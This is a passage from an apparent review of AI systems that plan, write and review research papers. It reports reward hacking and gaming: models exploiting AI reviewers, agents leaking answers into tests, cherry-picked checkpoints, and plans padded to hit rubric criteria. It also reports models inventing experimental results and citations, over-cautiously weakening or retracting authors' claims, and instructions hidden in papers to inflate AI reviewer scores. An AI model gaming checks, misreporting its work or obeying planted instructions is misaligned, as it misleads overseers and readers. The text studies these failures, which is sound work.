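Style explains part of the AI reviewer's preference. When Li and colleagues had a model rephrase 40% of the text in human papers without changing the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This 0.25-point gain is about as large as the one CycleResearcher got from preference training, although the two studies used different reviewers.

The written comments were more useful than the scores. Li and colleagues had a model revise 22 AI papers in response to the reviews, and human judges found improvements on 81 of 174 criticisms. They had first set aside 56 criticisms that no change to the text could resolve.

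CycleResearcher's example paper also shows how a conclusion can come before the evidence. The team says the model wrote the abstract before it planned the experiments, yet the published abstract reports "consistent patterns" across several kinds of network and calls the results "empirical evidence".

Weng and colleagues took several precautions against misuse. Their paper opens with a warning that they do not advocate using language models to write papers. The licence requires users to disclose their institution and purpose, and bans undisclosed use in submissions and any use in real peer review. Publishers can ask whether an author has had access to the models. They also provide a detector that identified the models' papers with about 98% accuracy, though rewriting the text can make detection harder.

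These measures mostly address hidden AI use, not false results. The required disclosure lists the "experimental results" among the sections written with the model's help. A reader could easily take this to mean the model described real results, when it may have invented them.

### Better reviewers

One response is to build a more careful reviewer. Zhu, Yang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on CycleResearcher, trained DeepReviewer on 13,378 ICLR submissions and their reviews. Other models had expanded each record into three steps, which DeepReviewer learned to follow:

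- **Novelty.** It turns questions about the paper into search terms, finds about 60 related papers and compares the submission with the ten most relevant.
- **Review.** It assesses the paper from several reviewers' points of view and suggests specific improvements.
- **Reliability.** It looks in the paper for evidence that supports each criticism, and states how confident it is.

DeepReviewer has 14 billion parameters but predicts review scores better than CycleReviewer, which has 70 billion. On ICLR 2024 papers, its mean squared error was 1.31, compared with 2.49 for CycleReviewer. It was only slightly better at picking the higher-scoring of two papers (62.4% correct compared with 61.6%), though the gap was larger on ICLR 2025 papers (64.0% compared with 59.3%). Its decisions to accept or reject the 2025 papers were right 68.8% of the time, but rejecting every paper would have done about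 as well, since the conference accepted only 31.1% of them.

DeepReviewer is also harder to manipulate. When Zhu and colleagues hid instructions in papers to get higher ratings, its average rating rose by 0.31 points, compared with 4.26 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. That makes it a safer reward model than many general-purpose models. However, its reliability step checks the criticisms against the paper without checking the paper against its code or data, so an invented table can pass as evidence.

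AI reviewers have improved a great deal since then. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. A reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. Such a reviewer would probably notice more contradictions between a method and its results than CycleReviewer did, but that wouldn't help it catch invented results that are consistent with the method. The AI reviewers' criticisms also overlapped much more than the human reviewers' did, so averaging several AI reviewers may not correct for flaws that they all miss.

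### Rewards from experiments that ran

By 2026, several teams had stopped basing the reward on the text and based it on the results of experiments instead. In *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), for example, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, and the reward depends on how well the trained model predicts new text. The agent can't raise this reward just by describing its edit more persuasively.

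Rewarding measured results causes other problems. In reinforcement learning experiments by Si and colleagues, the model settled on simple ideas. On one task, two of them made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 at the end. Complicated ideas more often failed to run and so earned nothing, which led training to favor safe ones. During development, models also repeatedly changed the code in a way that leaked the answers into the test, so the team had to lock the scoring code.

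The measure also has to capture what matters about the research. A single accuracy score works for a competition between training methods, but most papers make claims that one score can't settle. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) therefore built a judge that inspects the whole experiment. They removed one results figure from a published paper and had an agent, Faraday, recreate it by running the experiment or a faithful smaller version. Faraday is a 27-billion-parameter model that directs a coding agent based on GPT-5.5. It had one hour to recreate the figure, using a seventh of one data-centre chip.

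The judge, also based on GPT-5.5, can read the code, run it again and compare the new figure with the original. Its rubric covers the match between the figures, the support for the paper's claim, the experiment itself, the use of computing time and the agent's honesty. After reinforcement learning on 242 machine-learning tasks, Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of those tasks and on 60% of 68 new tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences.

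The judge can see differences in method that a reader of the paper can't. In one task, the original figure shows a neural network that has learned to produce a regular rhythm. When training failed at first, Faraday's coding agent tried to build the network by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5, working alone, used the network's starting values and extra training signals to steer it towards the rhythm, then picked a saved version that happened to show the desired result. Both approaches can lead to a similar figure and a similar paragraph about it, so the difference is visible only in the code.

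Falck and colleagues found that the judge's rankings matched those of human experts less closely than two experts' rankings matched each other. The scores were 0.19 and 0.30, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The team had deliberately chosen hard cases, on which the judge and a simpler version of it had disagreed. In a separate study, experts preferred Faraday's work to that of both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, but the team had selected cases where the judge had strongly favored Faraday, so the result doesn't show whether people would prefer its work on average.

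This kind of reward can penalise a model for reporting an experiment that never took place. But it has not yet replaced CycleReviewer, because Faraday starts with a published question, method and claim, and the judge can compare its work with the original figure. A new paper has no original to compare with. The rubric also doesn't reward good writing. When Falck and colleagues showed Faraday's work to researchers who had written four of the original papers, the feedback praised parts of the experiments but described one paragraph of the write-up as "particularly bad".

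## Can papers teach a model to plan research?

Rewards from real experiments are hard to fake, but they are slow to collect, and in fields such as medicine a model can't test thousands of plans on patients. Several teams have therefore trained models to write better plans without running any of them, using published papers as the standard. A paper describes a goal and at least one way to reach it. A developer can give a model only the goal, ask for a plan, and use the rest of the paper to judge the answer.

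### How a paper becomes a reward

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, turned about 6,900 machine-learning papers into training tasks, with similar collections for medicine and for preprints from eight quantitative fields. The method has five steps:

1. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, reads a paper and picks out up to three insights. For each one, it writes the goal the authors faced before they had the insight, 15 criteria for a good plan, and a short reference solution.
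2. Claude 4 Sonnet cuts each list to ten criteria and keeps the best of the three sets, so each paper yields one goal and one rubric.
3. The model in training, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, sees only the goal and writes eight plans of up to 750 words each.
4. A frozen copy of the same model, whose parameters never change, grades the plans with the rubric and the reference solution in hand.
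5. Reinforcement learning makes the plans that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

The copy is no more capable than the model it grades, but its task is easier, because checking whether a plan addresses a particular weakness takes less skill than identifying the weakness.

For each criterion, the grader also checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines. For example, that part must be specific, well justified and no more expensive than necessary. A criterion counts as met only if the grader finds no violation. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan is too long.

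One of the real goals concerns software tools that language models misuse because the manuals, written for people, are incomplete or wrong. The plan has to describe an automatic system that improves the manuals by learning from the models' attempts to use the tools. Here are three of the ten criteria, reworded, with two invented plans:

| Criterion | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| The system needs no manual work | A model rewrites the manual after each failed attempt: met | The same: met |
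| It explores a wide range of uses | "We will test diverse uses": not met, too vague | It rejects any test that closely resembles an earlier one: met |
| It works out when to stop editing | Not mentioned: not met | Five models debate every edit and vote on whether to stop: not met, needlessly expensive |
| Reward | 1/3, or 0.33 | 2/3, or 0.67 |

If these were the only two plans in the group, the average reward would be 0.5, and training would make plans like B more likely. If plan B ran over 750 words, its reward would drop to -0.33 and training would favor plan A.

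Imitating good plans worked much worse than reinforcement learning. When Goel and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Qwen3 model on the reference solutions, the share of criteria it met fell from 12.0% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 29.7%. The fine-tuned model copied the style of the solutions, down to the first word, but ignored requirements stated in the goal. The solutions were rather vague summaries, but they still met 24.1% of the criteria, so their quality can't explain the whole drop.

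### What experts thought of the plans

To check the scores, the team recruited 25 machine-learning experts, who spent 225 hours comparing plans from the trained model with plans from the original one. Three experts judged each of 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their judgements (the paper's abstract says 70% of goals). All three agreed on only 33 goals, and they chose the trained model's plan on 31 of those. The average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, so the plans improved, but the original ones were already decent.

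The experts thought the trained model's plans were sounder and met the requirements better, but the model won only 44% of the comparisons on clarity and 36% on feasibility.

The grader probably caused this. During training, the frozen copy's marks for the plans' efficiency rose, while those from Claude 4 Sonnet, whose grades weren't used in training, fell. After about 120 steps, the two graders' overall scores also began to diverge, and the plans filled up with superfluous details. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100. Like CycleResearcher, the model had started to exploit its reviewer, though here comparison with an outside grader revealed the problem.

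The experts also rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. This is reassuring about the extraction, since a language model wrote all the criteria.

### Medicine and other sciences

No experts judged the plans outside machine learning. Three AI judges (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet) graded them with the rubrics instead. Averaging their scores gives these shares of criteria met, in percent:

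| Goals from | Original model | Trained on machine learning | Trained on medicine | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 25.6 | 31.4 | 29.8 | 46.5 |
| Medicine | 39.6 | 41.2 | 45.0 | 59.0 |
| Recent preprints | 27.3 | 31.2 | 32.1 | 49.7 |

Training on medical papers improved the machine-learning plans almost as much as training on machine-learning papers did. On the preprints, it helped more than training on other preprints, which gave 30.6%. A model can't have learned how to train neural networks from medical papers, so it must have learned something more general. It may have learned good research habits, such as adding controls and justifying choices, or it may have learned what graders reward.

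A different test gives some reason to suspect the second. When the judges chose the better of two medical plans without the rubric, GPT-5 and Gemini preferred the trained model's plan 61% and 69% of the time, but Claude preferred it only 29% of the time. The judges split similarly on the preprints. Claude is the least trustworthy of the three, because it agreed with the experts' majority on machine learning only half the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5. But without Claude, the medical result depends on just two AI judges, and a bad medical plan can hurt people.

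GPT-5, which had none of this training, did far better than all the trained models. The method helps a small open model, but Goel and colleagues suggest it may mostly draw out planning abilities the model already had.

### When the goal gives away the criteria

Plan A met the first criterion in the example by repeating a requirement from the goal. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) calls this criterion leakage. If the rubric and the goal both require "a fully automated system", a model can earn reward by paraphrasing the goal, without planning anything.

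To measure leakage, they showed a language model each question with its rubric and asked which criteria it could infer from the question alone. Of five existing datasets, HealthBench, a test of medical answers, had the lowest share of such criteria, at 11.9%. The machine learning and preprint rubrics that Goel and colleagues had extracted had the highest shares, at 31.3% and 34.1%.

Some of this overlap is deliberate, because a good plan has to respect the user's constraints. The fine-tuned model that ignored them shows that models don't always do so. Under the guidelines, the grader must also reject a plan that claims to handle something without explaining how. Paraphrasing therefore earns credit only when the grader is lenient, as small models often are.

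PaperGym reduces leakage by separating the parts of a paper. A model sorts the content into goal, background, method and experimental design, leaving out the numerical results. It writes the question from the goal and background, and a reference answer from the method and experimental design. Another model proposes some criteria from the question alone and others from the question and answer, merges the two lists, and keeps the ten most important. In the manuals example, the fact that the manuals are unreliable could still be in the question, but the idea of rejecting repetitive tests would be only in the criteria.

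Leakage is 3.7% in the resulting 20,000 tasks, which come from computer science, physics and economics. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the criteria and judged whether they leaked, so an independent check might give a higher figure. The difference from the older datasets is large enough that it would probably remain.

Training has two stages. First, the model learns to match, word by word, the predictions it would make if it could see the rubric. Then it goes through reinforcement learning with the rubric as the reward. Together, the stages raised the average score on five tests by 4.8 to 5.6 points for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. As before, fine-tuning on the reference answers did little, and it made the largest model slightly worse.

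Wang, Lu and colleagues also compared three versions of the smallest model on 685 research goals. AI judges rated the version trained on PaperGym best 58.1% of the time, the version trained on RubricHub Science, another rubric dataset, 28.2%, and the untrained version 13.7%. PaperGym is evidently the better dataset here, but lower leakage may not be the reason, since the datasets differ in many other ways. Also, both trained versions had gone through only the first stage of training, where paraphrasing earns no reward.

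Lower leakage did not prevent other reward hacking. After the second stage, the model met more criteria, but its win rate against the untrained version fell from 73.6% to 68.2%. It had learned to write longer plans that touched on more of the rubric. The judges found these plans more original but less sound.

In another of their experiments, the smallest model scored 10.8 on a test of proposed methods before training and 14.2 after the first stage. It still reached 13.2 when the criteria came from the question alone, without the paper's method or experiments. Most of the improvement seems to come from a language model's existing knowledge of good plans, and only a little from the solution in the particular paper. The teacher model may therefore contribute more than the paper's text, as may also be true of the expanded papers in *Data Darwinism*.

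### Later papers as the test

A plan can also be compared with what researchers went on to do. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 2024 papers from three machine-learning conferences and tested them against papers from 2025. The model receives a research question and up to five earlier papers, then writes a proposal with a hypothesis, a method, claims of novelty and an experimental plan. A search program finds the ten 2025 papers most similar to the proposal, and GPT-4.1-mini scores how closely each one matches it. The proposal's score is the highest of the ten.

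The team fine-tuned the models on proposals reconstructed from the 2024 papers, with invented reasoning before each part, much like the writing trajectories. The best model's score rose from 63.0 to 69.7, a relative gain of 10.6%, and the other two models gained 4.6% and 5.2%. Without the invented reasoning, the best model reached only 65.1. Fine-tuning raised scores here, perhaps because the test rewards resemblance to papers, which models learn by imitating them.

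The experimental plans hardly improved, and for one of the three models they got worse.

The test is also easier than it sounds, because each question comes from one of the 2025 papers. The team told the model that extracted the questions to leave out the key ideas, but the question still reveals much of what has to be predicted. Before training, the best model scored 62.6 with the question alone, almost as high as with both the question and earlier papers, and 51.3 with the papers alone.

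Graduate students who had reviewed for conferences compared 60 of the trained model's proposals with proposals reconstructed from published papers. They preferred the model's proposal 25 times and the reconstructed one 25 times, with 10 ties. That is a good result for a 14-billion-parameter model, though the students judged summaries in a fixed format, which may make published ideas much less appealing.

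### Learning what other researchers value

Other teams have trained models to predict which ideas will succeed, then used the predictions as a reward. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded a small model for predicting a paper's main insight from the earlier papers it built on. Others based the reward on citations.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge model on 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, to pick the one with more citations. The best version was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training, and did equally well on papers published after its training data ended. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training. The judge also predicted which of two conference submissions had higher review scores, so it had learned more than how to predict citations.

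The team then used a smaller version of the judge to train a model that proposes follow-up ideas. Three AI judges preferred its ideas to those of the untrained model 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73.0% when an untrained judge supplied the reward, so training the judge on citations added only 8.5 points.

In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) point out that a judge trained on unrelated pairs can learn which topics are popular instead of which ideas are good. They trained their judge to predict citations from an idea and its research goal. Using these predictions as a reward raised the share of a model's ideas that an AI evaluation classed as impactful from 30.7% to 51.7%. Fine-tuning on the papers' own ideas lowered the share to 26.6%, the same pattern as with research plans.

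Citations measure attention, and a useful method can go uncited for years. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used measured results instead. They collected 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, with both methods in each pair tested on the same benchmark, and trained a model to predict which had scored higher. The model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. This is the best evidence here that papers can teach judgement about what works. However, it covers only methods that were good enough to publish, and a research planner mostly has to avoid methods that fall below that standard.

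*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate reward model for each researcher instead of applying a common standard. Two PhD students rated 2,000 ideas each. The resulting idea generators beat GPT-4.1 in 19 of 30 comparisons for one student and 17 of 30 for the other. Both results could easily be due to chance.

In a side result, a reward model trained on one student's ratings predicted the other student's preferences about 75% of the time. One trained on ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted the first student's preferences 54% of the time and the second's 46%, about as good as guessing. Two students are a tiny sample, and Haiku is a small model, but the finding matters because most of the results in this field depend on AI judges.

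### Conventional plans and untested ones

All of these rewards come from published research, so they may teach a model to plan what researchers would have done anyway. For example, one criterion in the rubric for the manuals example requires a trial-and-error method that imitates how people learn to use tools. A plan that corrected the manuals by analysing the tools' source code might work better, but it would lose that point.

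Goel and colleagues tried to limit this by asking for features essential to any valid plan. Experts approved 84% of the criteria, which suggests that the approach mostly worked. They also rely on the researcher to supply novelty by choosing the goal, which is reasonable for an assistant but not for a system that has to choose its own question.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues accept that their score favors mainstream work and can give a low rating to an original proposal that nobody pursued. Counting only the best match helps a little, because a proposal then has to resemble one particular paper and can't score well just by being typical of its topic. They still consider the score unsuitable as the only goal for a system meant to produce unconventional ideas, and recommend combining it with a reward for novelty or diversity.

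Most research is fairly conventional, so a model that could reliably plan a sound, ordinary study would be useful. A more serious problem is that none of the rubric or citation rewards depends on whether a plan works. Experts who compared plans for Goel and colleagues predicted, by 73% to 27%, that the trained model's plans would lead to better results, but similar expert predictions proved unreliable in the ideation–execution study.

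Goel and colleagues reply that running every plan is too slow, often impossible, and unethical in medicine. They add that supervisors also criticise students' plans before anyone carries them out. These reasons justify using rubrics for training, but they don't explain why nobody ran even a sample of the machine-learning plans afterwards.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues had a coding agent carry out two of their model's high-scoring proposals, with a little human help. The first proposal prompts a model to try several styles of reasoning. The paper reports a 4.17% gain in accuracy on competition mathematics, which is 50 correct answers out of 100 instead of 48. The new method made about 14 calls to the model per problem, compared with 5 for the old one. On a set of logic puzzles, it scored 88 and the old method scored 92. The second proposal, which merges several fine-tuned models into one, did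 better than an established method on some tests and worse on others.

Both proposals were therefore clear enough to carry out, unlike many AI-generated ideas. Nobody carried out the untrained model's proposals for the same questions, so it is unknown whether training improved them. Coding agents have made that comparison practical in machine learning. Having the same agent carry out a few dozen pairs of plans, one from each model, with the same budget would give better evidence of whether papers can teach planning than another round of scoring by AI judges.

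## How well do models write up research that has already been done?

Researchers can test how well a model writes up research by giving it the idea, code and results of a finished study and judging only the paper it writes. PAW-Bench covers only shorter pieces, but two benchmarks from April 2026 require whole papers. Both use published research, so each model-written paper can be compared with a human-written one.

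### Rebuilding published papers

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, had coding agents rewrite 51 papers from leading AI conferences of 2025 and 2026. For each paper, the agent received:

- an overview of the motivation, method and main results, averaging 463 words
- the figures and tables, with shortened captions
- the bibliography, with abstracts
- the code, if the authors had released it
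- a template with the original section headings and no text

The team scored presentation and false statements separately. For presentation, a rubric lists the points that each section should cover, and GPT-5.4 rates from 1 to 5 how fully the new section covers each one. This score mainly measures completeness, so a clumsily written section that covers every point can score well.

To find false statements, GPT-5.4 extracts the checkable claims and flags any that contradict the original paper. A second agent rechecks the flagged claims against the paper's source files and code. Only major contradictions count. For example, if the original authors trained a model for ten hours and the writing agent says twenty, the contradiction is major. A plausible detail that the original doesn't mention counts as neutral, even if the writing agent made it up.

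| Agent and model | Presentation | False statements per paper | Original references cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 3.26 | 10.2 | 27% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 3.59 | 3.0 | 43% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 3.49 | 12.0 | 24% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 3.86 | 10.4 | 58% |
| Claude Code, team of Sonnet 4.6 agents | 3.82 | 9.8 | 56% |

Claude Code presented the research better than Codex but made more false statements, which Miyai and colleagues see as a trade-off. However, both presentation and accuracy improved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6, so better presentation doesn't have to come with more false statements.

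The counting may also favor Codex. Contradictions are counted per paper, so an agent that makes more claims has more chances to get one wrong. GPT-5.4 also checked papers it had written, and may have missed mistakes that it would have caught in another model's work. The team checked 97 of the flagged contradictions by hand and confirmed 96% of them, but didn't look for ones that GPT-5.4 had missed.

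For 12 of the papers, the team also tried a longer overview, averaging 1,492 words, with more detail about the method and experiments. Sonnet 4.6's false statements fell from 9.8 to 2.3 per paper, and its presentation score rose from 3.83 to 4.17. Most of its mistakes had apparently come from filling in details that the short overview left out. This is consistent with the main test, where about 80% of the mistakes were in the method and experiment sections. A researcher who gives an agent sparse notes can expect it to invent plausible details in the same sections.

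### Dividing the writing among agents

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PaperOrchestra*, describe a writing system from Google. It organises existing models and does not train a new one, so any improvement comes from the scaffold. The user supplies a summary of the idea, a log of the experiments, a conference's LaTeX template and its guidelines for authors. Five agents then share the work:

1. The outline agent plans the figures, the literature search and the content of each section.
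2. The plotting agent draws charts and diagrams, and redraws them after criticism from a model that can read images.
3. The literature agent searches the web for related papers and looks each one up in Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. It drops any that it can't find there, then writes the introduction and the related-work section.
4. The section-writing agent builds tables from the log and writes the rest of the paper.
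5. The refinement agent revises the paper in response to simulated peer reviews, and undoes a revision if the review score falls.

A paper takes 60 to 70 calls to a model and about 40 minutes.

To test the system, the team collected 200 papers accepted at ICLR 2025 and the computer-vision conference CVPR 2025. They didn't have the authors' notes, so they had a model reconstruct the idea summary and the log from each finished paper. These logs are much tidier than real ones because they contain only results that the authors chose to publish, and the model has already turned the figures into written observations. The test therefore leaves out one of the harder parts of writing a paper, deciding which results to include.

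The team compared PaperOrchestra with a single call to a model and with the writing part of AI Scientist-v2, the successor to The AI Scientist. All three used the figures from the original papers. Two automated reviewers then accepted these shares of the papers:

| | CVPR, AI Scientist-v2's reviewer | CVPR, ScholarPeer | ICLR, AI Scientist-v2's reviewer | ICLR, ScholarPeer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
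| Original papers | 71% | 86% | 63% | 94% |
| PaperOrchestra | 48% | 84% | 22% | 81% |
| Single call | 33% | 71% | 4% | 72% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 22% | 70% | 11% | 64% |

Both reviewers rate PaperOrchestra above the other two systems and below the human authors, but they differ on how far below. ScholarPeer rates PaperOrchestra's CVPR papers almost as good as the originals, while the other reviewer accepts about a third as many of the system's ICLR papers as originals. These scores are more useful for ranking systems than for judging how close any of them is to a human author.

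Eleven AI researchers also compared papers based on 40 of the originals. PaperOrchestra's win rate was 14 to 38 percentage points higher than the other automated systems' for the whole paper, and 50 to 68 points higher for the literature review. Its literature reviews won or tied only 43% of comparisons with the human-written ones.

AI judges rated its literature reviews more favorably. On the CVPR papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 78.3 out of 100 and the human-written ones 71.1, but its preferences between literature reviews barely correlated with the researchers' (0.09). Song and colleagues looked into the disagreement and found that the AI judges rewarded visible structure, such as a set of paragraphs on the problem, the gap and the solution, while the researchers preferred dense facts and an argument that flowed.

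PaperOrchestra cites an average of 46 to 48 works per paper, compared with about 59 in the original papers and about 10 from a single model call. It found roughly 55% to 65% of the references that a model had classed as essential to the original paper, only slightly more than the single call did. It also found about 16% of the remaining references. Many of its additional references are therefore works that the original paper didn't cite, though some may still be relevant.

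The comparison with a single call can't isolate the effect of any one difference, because PaperOrchestra also has a multi-step literature search and several rounds of revision. The main scores don't include a count of false statements like the one in *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, so PaperOrchestra's papers could be better organised without being more accurate.

### Too much caution

AI judges preferred PaperOrchestra's revised papers to its drafts in about 80% of comparisons and never preferred the draft. But revising a paper to satisfy a reviewer can also change its claims.

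In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs so that each would hold up under peer review. The paragraphs came from 20 computer-science papers written before ChatGPT. Another model then counted the qualifications that had no basis in the original paragraph and checked whether each original claim had survived.

GPT-6 Astra added by far the most such qualifications, with 1.30 per 100 words in its paragraphs analysing results, compared with 0.04 in the originals and 0.08 in Claude Opus 5.5's versions. It also weakened or narrowed 38% of the authors' claims and retracted 7.9%, while no other model retracted more than 1%. In one case, the authors had found that summaries in the journal *eLife* were simpler than others, and their readability scores confirmed it. GPT-6 Astra wrote instead that "authorship and length alone do not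 establish the degree of simplification".

However, many of the changes were improvements. Two PhD students read the full papers and judged 58 claims from rewrites in which GPT-6 Astra had to address a reviewer's likely concerns. They agreed that 28 of its changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. The added qualifications were warranted less often. The students checked 60 of these, from three models, and agreed that 36 gave a careful reader no new information, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong.

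Whether models add unsupported qualifications depends heavily on the request. None of the models added any when asked only to polish a paragraph. When GPT-6 Astra was asked to make a paragraph scientifically accurate, with no mention of reviewers, it added about 80% as many as it did for peer review. It also added them when it wrote new paragraphs from a list of a paper's methods and results, which is closer to writing up a study from scratch.

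AI reviewers score this style higher. When Liao and colleagues deleted only the qualifications from the rewritten paragraphs, the AI reviewers' overall score fell by 0.82 points out of 10, though part of the drop may come from lost content. Four PhD students who read GPT-6 Astra's paragraphs thought the ones written for reviewers were harder to read and sounded less certain than the polished ones. Four readers are too few to settle this, but a developer who trains a writing model on AI review scores, as Weng and colleagues did with CycleResearcher, may be teaching it to add caveats that readers don't need.

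### Phrases that models overuse

A related habit is repeatedly telling the reader what the paper does not claim, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, counted "rather than" in 4,744 language-technology papers from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026. Its rate rose from 0.13 to 0.99 per 1,000 words. They also had models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. When given those from 2019 papers, GPT-6 Sol used the phrase 1.98 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.11 in the originals.

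Most uses of the phrase are harmless. Two of the researchers labelled a sample without knowing which year each sentence came from. One found 12% of the uses from 2026 annoying and the other found 8%, and they found almost none of those from 2019 annoying. They rarely agreed on which ones. But a 2026 paper uses the phrase eight times on average, so they estimate that about half of that year's papers contain at least one use that annoys a given reader.

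Models are unlikely to have picked up this habit from older papers, where the phrase is rare. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that preference training caused it. In open preference datasets, raters tended to choose answers that used the phrase, and open reward models scored sentences higher with it than without it. However, they found that Tülu 3 used the phrase no more often after preference training than before. Preference training may still explain the habit in commercial models, whose preference data are secret.

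Earlier models had other writing habits. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) compared 20,259 language-technology papers from 2020 to 2022 with 17,501 from mid-2023 to 2024. Plain words such as "use" and "then" became less common, while "utilize" and "subsequently" became more common. To check whether language models were responsible, they had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022 papers, and it made many of the same substitutions. Its versions also had longer words and a less varied vocabulary.

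Yet 20 language-technology researchers who compared 200 of the pairs tended to find GPT-3.5's versions clearer and more exciting. The average preference was modest, at 0.44 points for clarity on a scale where 2 is the strongest. A model can make a paragraph clearer when that is its only task. This is compatible with the finding that GPT-6 Astra's paragraphs were hard to read, because those readers compared two model-written versions, and the harder one was written to address a reviewer's likely concerns.

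### Invented references

Galactica could produce convincing titles for papers that don't exist, and later models still do this when they write references from memory. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, and the models invented between 14% and 95% of the references.

Many such references end up in published papers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences and their workshops. They used a program to find cited titles that were missing from the main databases, then checked these by hand. They found at least one invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, a rise from 0.28% to 2.59% of papers. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search covered only some kinds of citation. Sakai and colleagues warn that a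 false reference doesn't prove that an author used AI, since the author may have copied it from a reference manager or Google Scholar.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest count of invented references, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It measured how many cited titles couldn't be found anywhere and subtracted the share that was already untraceable before ChatGPT. It estimates that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. By August of that year, these made up 0.39% of all references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts preprints in social science and law. Most of the affected papers had only a few invented references among many real ones, which suggests that authors accepted a model's suggestions without checking each one.

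An audit in *The Lancet* found far fewer fabricated references, with 4,046 in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many in the same archive for August 2025 alone. The audit counted references it classed as fabricated, while their estimate includes any rise in untraceable titles, whatever the cause. The scale is therefore uncertain, but both studies found a steep increase from mid-2024. In the audit, the rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 57 in early 2026.

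Peer review catches few of these references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, each after review by three to five people. Zhao and colleagues compared biology preprints with their published versions and found that 85% of the invented references were still there. According to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, started it after an AI tool added a false reference to a paper he had only asked it to polish. Several rounds of review missed the reference before an editor noticed it.

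Letting a model search the web helps, but doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten models and research agents that could search the web. Between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited didn't work and weren't in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so those addresses had probably never existed.

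The team then gave three models a small program that checks whether a link works. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged. PaperOrchestra avoids this weakness because its literature agent discards any paper it can't find in the database. The Codex agents in *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* had the original bibliography and cited nothing outside it.

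These checks establish only that a source exists. A real paper may be cited for a claim it doesn't address, and detecting this requires reading the paper.

Papers written with AI help are also likely to become training data. ByteDance's writing trajectories include papers from as late as January 2026, when many authors were already writing with language models. Removing the reference lists would have kept out most invented references but not the model-like phrasing. Future models may therefore learn some of these habits from papers as well as from preference training.

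### What still needs a person

Some errors in a paper come from the writing and others from the research. Suppose an experiment's log gives an accuracy of 78%. If the model writes 87%, that is a writing error, and a program can catch it by comparing the paper with the log. If the model correctly writes 78%, but a bug had let the tested system see the answers, the error comes from the research. Neither April benchmark would detect this second error, because both use the original publication as the ground truth.

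By this standard, writing errors include invented references, misdescribed methods, and claims stronger or weaker than the results support. Models can now draft nearly all of the text, and programs can check that references exist and that numbers match the log. Someone who understands the research still has to judge whether a source supports a claim and how strong a conclusion should be.

The method section also needs checking by someone who knows what was done. Even with the longer overview, Sonnet 4.6 made more than two major false statements per paper, and a reader who hadn't seen the experiments would probably have missed them. Newer models probably make fewer, and a researcher who ran the experiments can find those in an hour or two of careful reading. When an end-to-end system has done the research, nobody has that knowledge, and the paper can only be checked against the system's own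 records.

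## What have systems that produce whole papers achieved?

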